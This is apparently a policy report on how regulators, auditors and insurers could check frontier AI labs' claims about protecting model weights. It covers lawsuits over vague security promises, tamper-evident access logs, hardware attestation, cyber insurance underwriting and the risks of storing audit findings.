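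By early December no judge had ruled on the allegations. California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. Eighty violations would bring at most $400,000 in penalties, but courts can count every misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The court orders could matter more than the money, since a judge could require OpenAI to let an outsider inspect its monitoring.

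Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, not damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, so this case may be harder to win.

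### Whether lawsuits make labs say less

A careless lab risks being sued over false claims if it makes precise security promises, but has little to fear from such lawsuits if it promises nothing. This gives careless labs an incentive to avoid precise promises. In the SolarWinds case, for example, the court let the lawsuit proceed over the company's specific statements but not its vague ones. California's SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

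Some labs' security promises are certainly hard to disprove.

| Lab and date | What it promised or described | How a court could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Two people must approve access to weights | Examine the access records |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor" | Ask experts, or look at whether criminals got in |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security "generally aligned" with a particular RAND level | Compare its controls with RAND's list, then argue about "generally" |
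| Meta, February 2025 | Protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Decide what was practicable for Meta |

Meta's wording for its most dangerous category of models would be the hardest to use in court, because the company could defend almost any level of security by arguing that more would have cost too much.

But Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote these promises well before California sued OpenAI, so that case can't explain the wording. Lawyers may have been cautious anyway, and the labs may not have known what they would be able to achieve. Anthropic published its list of ten controls only two months before it filed to go public, when it had strong reason to think about lawsuits, though it redacted the caveats to six of them.

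Labs also promise less for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect. Anthropic had written the standard itself and could change it at will, and a company with that freedom can avoid breaking a promise by weakening it instead of improving its security.

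The worry about vague security claims is therefore reasonable, but the evidence that lawsuits cause the vagueness is weak. Stronger evidence would be a lab deleting precise statements after a court ruling.

Defence contractors have less room to be vague because they must give the government a numerical score for their security. MORSECORP had to report a score rather than write that its security was "generally aligned" with the standard, and the false score made the case against it simple. A law could likewise require every frontier lab to state how many human and automated accounts can copy its weights, whether its clusters block outbound traffic by default, and how long it keeps access logs. A senior manager would sign the answers and send them to the regulator in confidence. Refusing to answer would be a violation, and an insider who knew that an answer was false would have a specific false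 statement to report.

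## Access logs and hardware attestation as proof

A manager who signs a statement about how many accounts can copy a lab's weights may be lying or mistaken. Computers can supply some of the same information in a form that is much harder to falsify, even for the company that owns them. One tool for this is a tamper-evident log, which lets outsiders detect any later change or deletion. Another is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what software a distant computer is running.

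Access logs and hardware attestation are suited to checking two of the controls that Anthropic says it uses: the two-person rule for access to weights and the limit on which programs may run on protected machines. The public currently has to take both on trust.

### Hashes and a four-entry tree

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a 2-terabyte weights file. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. No one has publicly shown a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore identify a file without revealing it.

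Suppose a lab's access log has four entries:

1. 09:00: Ana asks for access to the weights.
2. 09:04: Ben approves.
3. 09:06: Carla approves.
4. 09:07: Server 12 decrypts the weights.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for an experimental internet protocol, define a tree that summarises such a log in one hash. The lab hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

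```
            R
          /   \
        P       Q
       / \     / \
     L1   L2 L3   L4
```

The lab computes L1 = H(0, entry 1), and computes L2, L3 and L4 the same way from entries 2, 3 and 4. It then computes P = H(1, L1, L2), Q = H(1, L3, L4) and R = H(1, P, Q). The first input, 0 or 1, marks whether the rest is an entry or a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

To show an auditor that entry 4 is in the log, the lab provides an inclusion proof, which consists of L3 and P. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get L4, combines it with L3 to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks that the result is R. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries. Even in a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

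However, log entries are easy to guess. An auditor who held L3 could try "09:06: Carla approves" and similar phrases until the hash matched. The lab can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

### Why somebody outside must hold the root

The tree alone does not stop the lab from deleting entry 4, rebuilding the tree and giving everyone the new root. Every proof from the new tree would work. The deception fails if an outside witness, such as a regulator or an audit firm, already holds the original root, R.

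Suppose the lab later adds three entries. The new root is H(1, R, N), where N is a hash that covers the three new entries. The lab sends the witness the new root and N, which together form a consistency proof. The witness combines N with its own copy of R and checks that the result matches the new root. If somebody has deleted entry 4, the first four entries of the rebuilt log no longer hash to R. Finding an N that hides this would require breaking the hash function.

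The witness learns nothing about the entries' contents and stores very little, about 17 MB a year at one root a minute. Frequent roots help because an intruder can still alter an entry before the lab sends the first root that covers it. A failed proof shows only that somebody changed the record. To learn what is missing, investigators need a second copy of the log, which another company could hold in encrypted form.

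Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different readers. A lab might send one log to the witness and show the auditor another. The auditor can catch this by getting the root directly from the witness. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, includes a similar check, in which outside parties verify a log and sign it.

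### The precedent of website certificates

Browsers have relied on logs of this kind for years. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. Hundreds of organisations can issue certificates, and a false certificate lets a thief impersonate the site. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other companies.

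Certificate Transparency, described by Laurie and colleagues, puts certificates in public logs so that website owners can look for ones they did not order. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, a large issuer, had created certificates for Google's domain without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after a few minutes with the logs, and Symantec then admitted to 164 others, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google could use the logs to show that Symantec's account of its own conduct was wrong, and a regulator would want to be able to do the same with an AI lab's logs.

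The system works partly because major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, so an issuer gains little by keeping a certificate out of the log. It also works because website owners know which certificates they ordered and can spot any they didn't. A lab would need an equivalent of both. Its machines should be unable to decrypt the weights without creating a log entry, and someone who can recognise a suspicious entry has to read the log. For example, each engineer could receive a weekly list of the accesses recorded under their name and report any they had not made.

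### How remote attestation works

A log records what happened, but an outsider also needs to know that the software writing the log is the software the lab described. Remote attestation provides evidence of this in four steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** As the computer starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a running value in the chip: new value = H(old value, hash of the next program). If anybody has altered one program, the final value changes.
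2. **A key in the chip.** The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key that is meant never to leave it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
3. **A signed report.** The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. An old report won't work because it contains the wrong number.
4. **Comparison.** The outsider checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, then compares the measurements with a list of approved software.

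*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the computer started with approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of that evidence depends on the chip's design, how current the list of approved software is, and how much the outsider trusts the manufacturer. Someone must also examine the software before approving it, because a hash can identify a program but can't show that it is safe.

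Attestation is most useful for weights when a lab combines it with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, in an isolated area that the computer's own operating system cannot read. A lab can encrypt its stored weights and have a key server release the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing for key parts of AI systems fourth in importance. It cautions that labs must also work out how to load models, connect many machines and monitor them without losing too much speed.

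### What current AI chips support

NVIDIA designed its Blackwell chips to protect model weights while the chips run a model. The chips have a hardware root of trust, the part of the chip that the rest of the system relies on for attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how countries could check one another's AI development, lists Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the other chip designers that have built or announced versions of confidential computing.

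*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these features need more research and development before they can prove to a regulator what an AI chip is doing. It repeats an earlier finding that the protection could not cover several AI chips working together, which would rule out frontier models because they are too large for one chip. NVIDIA now says its protection extends to the connections between chips, so that obstacle seems to be shrinking for finished models, but training a model across tens of thousands of chips is much harder to cover.

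### What outsiders can check at Apple

Apple runs the best-known public system of this kind. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone and are meant to keep customers' data private even from Apple's staff. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company puts the measurements of all the servers' code in an append-only public log. A customer's phone sends data only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple also publishes the software and gives researchers tools to run it on a Mac.

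Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. Researchers may therefore find a problem only after the servers have handled customers' data for weeks. But Apple could not remove a bad release from the log without being noticed, so it has good reason not to log one.

Apple's system, the most advanced public example of machine evidence, still depends on people inspecting equipment, because remote checks can't show whether somebody tampered with a server before it was installed. Apple photographs the components in high resolution, seals each server and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. It has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use.

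Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review, objects that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the signatures can guarantee to customers. Apple partly addressed this when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there relies on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers for components that could leak customers' data. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple still decides which software its phones will trust.

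An AI lab would be protecting its own file rather than its customers' data, and it probably wouldn't publish the programs that run its best model. An auditor could instead read those programs at the lab and publish only their hashes.

### A claim about weights that outsiders could check

Suppose a lab claims that its weights are decrypted only on approved machines and that two people approve every access. To support this, the lab encrypts the weights and keeps the key on an attested key server. When an employee requests access, two colleagues sign their approval with physical security keys, and the machine that will use the weights sends an attestation report. The key server checks the signatures and the report, then writes a log entry. It releases the decryption key only after the witness has countersigned the log's new root.

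| Part of the claim | What the lab logs | What chips attest | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved machines decrypt the weights | Every release of the key, with the machine's identity and the hash of the weights | The receiving machine's software | An auditor reads the approved software and inspects the machines |
| Two people approve every access | The request and both signed approvals | The key server's software | An auditor checks that the approvers are real, different people |
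| Nobody can go around the key server | The creation of the key and any backups | The software that creates the key | An auditor watches the lab create the key |
| Nobody has edited the log | Every change to the lists of software and approvers | The log server's software | The witness holds the latest root |

With this log, an auditor could use a program to check every recorded access instead of relying on a sample, and could use the witness's root to confirm that no records had disappeared.

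The lab would depend on the witness to keep its service running. If a single witness were offline 1% of the time, the lab could not release keys for about 88 hours a year. If there were three independent witnesses and signatures from any two were enough, this would fall to less than three hours a year.

Requiring approval for "every access" is also harder than it sounds. If 5,000 servers run the model for customers and each restarts once a week, the key server handles more than 700 requests a day. Employees who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them. A better system would have two people approve a software version and a group of machines for a week, then give those machines their keys automatically. Copying the weights anywhere else could still require two individual approvals. The lab should then change its public claim, since the original wording would be false.

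### What the evidence would leave unproved

An engineer who kept an unencrypted copy of the weights on a research machine could use it without contacting the key server, so the claim would be false even though the log was complete and correct. Because a log can't rule out events it doesn't cover, auditors would also have to search for stray copies and compare the list of approved machines with the lab's purchases and cloud bills.

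A log that starts in January 2027 also contains no record of copies made in 2026. A lab can avoid this problem with a new model by encrypting the weights from the start of training, but for existing models it can prove only who gained access after the log began.

Approved software can have flaws too. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used the research tools Apple provides to find a flaw in the software that sets up Apple's servers, and received $150,000. Attestation could not have revealed the flaw, because the server software was exactly what Apple had published. Publishing the software allowed the researcher to find it, which supports Apple's approach but also shows how much that approach depends on skilled people reading the code.

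If a thief steals the security keys of two approvers, the log will contain two valid approvals. The weekly list of accesses might alert the engineers whose names the thief used, but a spy on the staff would ignore it. The log would still help investigators because the spy could not erase the entry. Victims of past state intrusions often had no logs left to search.

Attestation also does not reliably show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a customer could check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. A key server with the same weakness might release the decryption key to the wrong machine.

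Physical access is a further limit on hardware attestation. SecurityWeek and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) report that researchers with physical access to a server defeated some Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chip protections in 2025 and 2026. After the 2025 work, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) replied that such attacks were outside the scope of their products' protection.

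The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues, much as the manufacturers do, that the chips are designed to resist hostile software, so customers must judge the building's security separately. Schneier (2025), by contrast, argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to stop.

How useful attestation is depends on whom it is meant to catch. A lab worried about outside thieves can protect its servers with guards and cameras, and attestation then adds useful protection against hackers who get in over the network. Attestation gives less assurance to a regulator that suspects the lab itself, because the lab or its cloud provider controls physical access to the servers. The highest audit level therefore requires hardware inspections as well as signed reports.

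All of these methods also rely on cryptography. The National Security Agency has warned about undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. If one of these discoveries affects digital signatures or hash functions, the lab that made it might be able to forge the evidence meant to check the lab. Logs should at least be able to switch to new cryptographic methods, as Certificate Transparency's can.

### Pilots and proposals

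Most trials so far have used these tools to test models without exposing them, not to prove that a lab guards its weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a design in which the lab and an outside tester agree on a program that runs the tests without letting the tester read individual weights. The chip then signs the results. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined used some of the same technology.

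*Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a public log. A protected machine runs agreed tests on a model and publishes a signed record linking the model's hash to the result. A machine that later serves the model to customers checks the hash and stops if it has received a different model. The protocol is designed to check how models behave, but a key server could use the same hash check to record which weights a machine had decrypted.

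Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and labs to fund research on the tools that the top two audit levels require, and they ask the leading labs to pilot those audits early. Weight security would be a good first pilot. A lab could make the two-approver claim about one model, and testers could try to obtain a decoy copy of the weights without leaving a log entry. If they succeeded, the regulator would learn of an access route that the log doesn't record, which examining the log alone could not reveal.

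### What it would cost

The logs would be cheap, since they contain short text entries and the witness stores only roots. Confidential computing costs more because it slows the chips down. NVIDIA reports that inference (running a finished model) reaches up to 98% of normal speed. If the hypothetical lab from earlier spent $5 billion a year on running its models, a 2% slowdown would cost it about $100 million, half of what it pays for high security effort. The slowdown could be larger, since the 98% figure is a best case reported by the company that sells the chips.

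The larger burden may be on engineers' time. Apple left remote log-in tools and general-purpose logging off its servers, so its staff cannot log in to a faulty machine to inspect it. A lab could accept similar limits on servers that run a finished model, but researchers change their programs many times a day, and someone would have to review and approve every new version before it could access the weights. If reviewers fell behind, managers would be tempted to approve a general tool that could run any code, and attestation would then reveal almost nothing about what the machine was doing.

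A lab could start by logging every release of its decryption keys and sending the log's roots to an outside witness, which requires no new AI chips. It could then add attestation to the key server and the machines that serve customers. Research clusters would come last because they are the hardest to restrict, although they often hold a lab's most capable unreleased models.

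## Cyber insurance underwriting

Insurers have a financial reason to find out how secure their clients are, because they may have to pay for a break-in, while an auditor who misjudges a lab's security still keeps the fee. Insurers assess clients' security through underwriting, in which they decide whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what terms.

American officials once hoped that cyber insurers would do much of a security regulator's job. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The department expected insurers to charge lower premiums to companies with good security, much as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

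### How an insurer judges a company

The applicant fills in a form about its security, and the insurer may scan the applicant's systems over the internet. Before selling a large policy, underwriters usually also interview the head of security. They may refuse cover unless the applicant has certain controls. Then they set a price, a limit (the most they will pay) and exclusions (losses they won't pay for).

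| Step | What it can reveal about effort | What the insurer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Which controls the company says it has, and sometimes its security budget | Nearly all the answers |
| Outside scan | Whether the company fixes known flaws in systems that face the internet | Everything inside the network, including who can copy model weights |
| Interview | Whether the head of security knows the weak points | That the account is complete |
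| Required controls | Whether the company will pay for particular controls | That the controls cover every system |
| Price | Little, if it depends mostly on size and industry | That any practice earning a discount continues all year |
| Limits and exclusions | Little, since much of the wording is standard | How carefully the company guards against losses it must bear itself |

A truthful answer on an insurer's form can still mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may use multi-factor login but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they write that clients and brokers press insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that required inspections could lose customers to one that asked only for a form.

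Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have begun to scan clients continuously and obtain information from their cloud providers. This is much better evidence than a ticked box. A cloud provider could confirm that a lab's accounts require multi-factor login, but probably not that the second person who approves access to the weights reads the requests.

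### What American insurers ask and charge

American insurers must file many of their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 of these filings, dated 2007 to 2017, from New York, Pennsylvania and California. They compared 67 policies, including some from insurers' websites, and found 17 kinds of covered loss and 58 exclusions.

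The researchers' slides, also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, describe 44 security questionnaires and 96 pricing schedules. Insurers asked about access controls, outsourcing, past incidents and security spending, which the researchers considered a reasonable set of questions. The answers often had little effect on the price. Insurers used three main methods:

- **A flat rate.** One insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It added a margin and charged every small business $153.
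- **A rate based on size.** One schedule started at $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets and rose to $45,000 for one with $100 billion. Insurers then adjusted the price for the client's industry.
- **A rate adjusted for security.** A Californian insurer multiplied the price by 0.80 to 0.90 if the client had a written security policy and reviewed it yearly, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it did neither.

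Some formulas combined several security adjustments, so a careful company could earn a larger discount. But insurers told regulators that they had copied competitors' rates or borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance.

Even a generous discount on premiums would be too small to change a frontier lab's behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. At the top rate, $300 million of cover would cost the hypothetical lab $1.5 million a year. If good security cut the premium by a third, the lab would save $500,000, but high effort costs it $200 million.

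### Whether insurers improve security

Insurers could still improve security by demanding the right controls. In 2017 Daniel Woods and colleagues compared 24 application forms from British and American insurers with two leading lists of recommended controls and found a gap between the forms and the lists. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* later compared forms with three security standards and found that insurers particularly neglected governance, incident response and recovery. A lab with poor incident response may notice a thief but react too late.

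In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Clients who said they had hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were several times less likely to suffer an incident. Multi-factor login was linked to a smaller reduction. Companies that harden their systems probably take other precautions too, so hardening may not explain the whole gap. The data also come mostly from ordinary crime, so they are weak evidence of which controls would stop an intelligence service.

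Better data are hard to get, partly because of the lawyers insurers provide after a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, since a plaintiff might use that record in court.

The best evidence in insurers' favour is the spread of multi-factor login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers some of the credit for making it standard. Trout says insurers now also agree on requiring software that monitors individual computers for intruders. Nobody knows how much insurers contributed, because companies had other reasons to adopt both measures. Still, refusing cover is a much stronger incentive than offering a small discount.

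Insurers' profits are poor evidence that they can judge security. In 2017, despite two enormous cyberattacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout's figures. An insurer can make money by predicting the average loss of a thousand hospitals without knowing which are careless, but five frontier labs are too few for that approach to work.

### Checking the answers after a loss

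International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, applied to the insurer Travelers for cover in 2022. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* reports that the company answered "yes" when asked whether it required multi-factor login for administrative or privileged access. Travelers issued a $1 million policy in April. In May the company suffered a ransomware attack, apparently its second in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

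According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers investigated and alleged that the manufacturer had used multi-factor login to protect only its firewall, not its servers. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that in August both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, which left the manufacturer with no cover for any claim. Because they agreed, no court had to decide whether the manufacturer's answer about multi-factor login was false.

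The threat of such an investigation gives applicants a reason to answer carefully. But Travelers could have discovered the gap before selling the policy, and an insurer that can cancel after a loss has less reason to pay for early checks. An insurer facing a claim also has an interest in finding faults, so its conclusions need the same scrutiny as a client's answers.

### Cover for AI companies in 2025 and 2026

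In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes such exclusions spreading through general and professional liability insurance. Many other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

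Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI. The labs themselves have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of the hypothetical theft's $20 billion cost. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

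Several start-ups hope to fill the gap, including AIUC, Armilla AI and Testudo. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that underwriters use audits, red teams and repeated technical tests instead of yearly questionnaires. These methods would reveal more about a policyholder's efforts to prevent losses. But the proposal concerns AI agents that make mistakes or that outsiders manipulate, and an insurer could test a customer-service agent thoroughly without learning who can copy the model behind it.

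Much of the case for AI insurance comes from people who would profit from it. Trout works for AIUC and wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of its founders. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. The shortage of cover is real, since Anthropic also reports it and does not sell insurance. The advocates' commercial interest is more of a reason for caution when they argue that insurance would make AI safer.

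### Why weight theft is hard to insure

An insurer covers its client's losses, which in the earlier example are only $1 billion of the $20 billion total. A liability insurer would pay the other victims only if the lab were legally responsible, and a court might instead blame the spies who stole the model. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others unless the law makes them liable.

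A lab might struggle to recover even its own loss if its intellectual property is stolen. Romanosky and colleagues list such theft among the common exclusions, although some policies did not exclude theft caused by a breach.

Exclusions for state attacks are more serious. Cyber policies have long excluded acts of war, but insurers found this wording hard to apply. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers invoked the war exclusion, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

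In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers that from March 2023 their cyber policies must have clearer exclusions, covering at least state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. The quiet theft of a model might not do that much damage, so a policy with only the minimum exclusion could still cover a lab for it. Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks, and some of these exclusions may be broader than the Lloyd's minimum.

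An insurer that would not pay for a theft by Chinese intelligence has no financial reason to find out whether the lab could stop one. It might closely examine the defences against criminals and sell the lab a policy on good terms. That policy would give a regulator some evidence about whether the lab meets SL3, but almost none about whether it meets SL4.

Insurers have no loss history for stolen frontier models. Trout answers that they have priced rare disasters accurately before. They estimated one serious nuclear incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. But people notice serious reactor accidents, and if thefts of model weights go undetected, insurers could collect premiums for a decade and wrongly conclude that the risk was small.

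Even a well-informed insurer normally keeps what it learns private. It can refuse to cover a careless lab, or charge it a higher premium, without having to tell the regulator or the public why.

### The case for compulsory cover

A law could force labs to carry insurance against disasters that policies now exclude. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) bases this idea on nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. In a 2025 article, Trout proposes that a few frontier developers each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not buy it from "captives", which are insurers that they own.

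Suppose the hypothetical lab had to pay $2 billion in damages after any theft and had to insure against that liability. If every theft led to a claim, the insurer would expect to pay $200 million a year under low effort and $80 million under high effort. If premiums reflected that difference, the lab would save $120 million a year by choosing high effort, which is most of the $140 million incentive it needs. High effort would not lower the premium if the insurer based it only on the lab's size.

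Basing premiums on past claims could be worse, because a careful lab detects a larger share of its breaches and can therefore claim more. With the detection rates used earlier, claims would average $30 million a year for a careless lab and $64 million for a careful one, so the careful lab would pay higher premiums. The scheme therefore works only if the insurer inspects the lab's defences, with at least the access that AAL-2 auditors have.

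The cover would also be hard to buy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that few insurers would offer much more than $500 million. He suggests either a mutual, which is an insurer that the labs would own together, or a pool that the government would force insurers to join. In a mutual of five equal members, one $2 billion claim would cost each lab $400 million, so the labs would have good reason to check on one another. But they are fierce competitors, and each would have to show its worst weaknesses to inspectors who work partly for its rivals.

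Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurance would lead to much more care. They expect insurers to price crudely and help clients avoid lawsuits, and they would rather see governments require audits, tests and incident reports directly. Their position is the more convincing one for weight theft, because compulsory cover needs new liability rules, a new insurer and inspectors who understand state attackers, whereas a regulator could send the same inspectors without new liability rules or an insurer. Insurance would add somebody who loses money when an inspection is too lenient, which is valuable but probably not worth waiting for.

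A regulator could use labs' existing insurance by requiring them to hand over, in confidence, their completed application forms, scan results and lists of exclusions. The forms would show what each lab told its insurer, which can cancel the policy over a false answer. Inspectors could then check those answers before a theft occurs.

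## Sharing audit findings without helping attackers

An inspector who compared a lab's insurance form with its access lists and logs would have notes on every gap. A regulator needs that detail, because if the inspector reported only that "access controls need improvement", the regulator could not tell an overdue paperwork review from an account that can copy the weights without triggering an alarm. But a note naming the account would save a foreign intelligence service months of searching, and it would remain useful for as long as the account worked.

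A regulator that collected such notes from every lab would also be worth attacking. A US agency that held the security plans of chemical plants has already been attacked.

### The breach of CISA's chemical-security tool

From 2007 to 2023, plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals had to describe their security to the US government through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. On 23 January 2024, a hacker broke into the system, which CISA ran. CISA (2024) told the affected companies that the hacker had planted a web shell, a hidden program that accepts commands over the internet, on an Ivanti remote-access device and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the break-in on 26 January and took the system offline.

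The hacker may have had access to:

- surveys of which chemicals each plant held, how it stored them and how the site was laid out
- assessments of each plant's weaknesses, such as poor training or too few resources
- plans describing the security measures a plant had or intended to add
- personal details of employees and visitors whom the government had checked for links to terrorism.

According to SC Media, the breach may have affected more than 100,000 people, and the web shell got past Ivanti's temporary fixes and its tool for detecting tampering.

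CISA found no evidence that the hacker had copied any data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. After an intrusion, "no evidence" is often a weak finding, but CISA had encrypted all the files and said the hacker could not have reached the keys with that kind of access. If that is right, any stolen copies would have been unreadable. Outsiders have to rely on CISA's account, because all the investigators it named worked for CISA or its parent department.

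CISA sent its letter on 20 June, nearly five months after it found the intrusion. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that its reporters had revealed the incident in March. A plant could have changed its guards' routines before the letter arrived if it had known that someone might have its security plan, though it couldn't easily have moved its storage tanks.

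CISA's legal authority to run the programme had lapsed six months before the breach, but the system still held submissions going back to 2007. A regulator of AI labs should delete technical details once it no longer needs them, though CISA may have had good reasons to keep its submissions, since Congress could have revived the programme. Collecting less data can also make it harder to warn people after a breach. CISA had never gathered contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the companies to warn them.

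### Auditors as targets

If a private auditor keeps the findings, attackers can target the auditor instead. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, someone stole an API key from a researcher's poorly protected server and used it for three weeks to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits. In May, after a tip-off, METR found that hackers were systematically probing its public systems. One of those systems had a bug that could expose unpublished test data, and METR had accidentally stored some sensitive output from AI models there. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, which METR believes the hackers never discovered.

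METR (2026) had already described its six levels of confidentiality in February, with information about unreleased models restricted to the staff who test them. Staff refer to each of these models by a codename like "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which lab made it. These measures would limit what one careless employee or stolen account could reveal. But an intelligence service would probably try harder than the May hackers, who appeared to want money or access to models.

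### Ways to share less

| Method | What the reader learns | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a restricted full report | The public learns the conclusion, and the regulator learns everything | Little from the summary, but everything from a stolen full report |
| Delay until repair | The details, but late | Weaknesses the lab has fixed, which other labs may still have |
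| Inspection at the lab with no copies taken | The regulator learns what its inspectors saw and concluded | Nothing technical from the regulator's computers, but a spy could recruit an inspector |
| Legally protected category | Authorised readers learn everything | As much as before, if the attacker can break in |
| Pass or fail | Whether the lab met the standard | Which lab to attack first |

Brundage and colleagues favour publishing summarised or redacted audit reports while giving the full versions to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This gives each reader a suitable amount of detail, but every additional full copy must also be protected.

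A stolen copy of the audit findings is less useful to attackers if labs fix weaknesses quickly. Suppose auditors find 60 serious weaknesses a year across five labs, and the regulator deletes the details of each one once the lab has fixed it. If repairs take 90 days on average, a thief who broke into the regulator's systems would find details of about 15 weaknesses that were still unfixed. If repairs took 30 days, the thief would find about five. Publishing the details after a repair is fairly safe, provided the regulator first warns any other lab using the same software.

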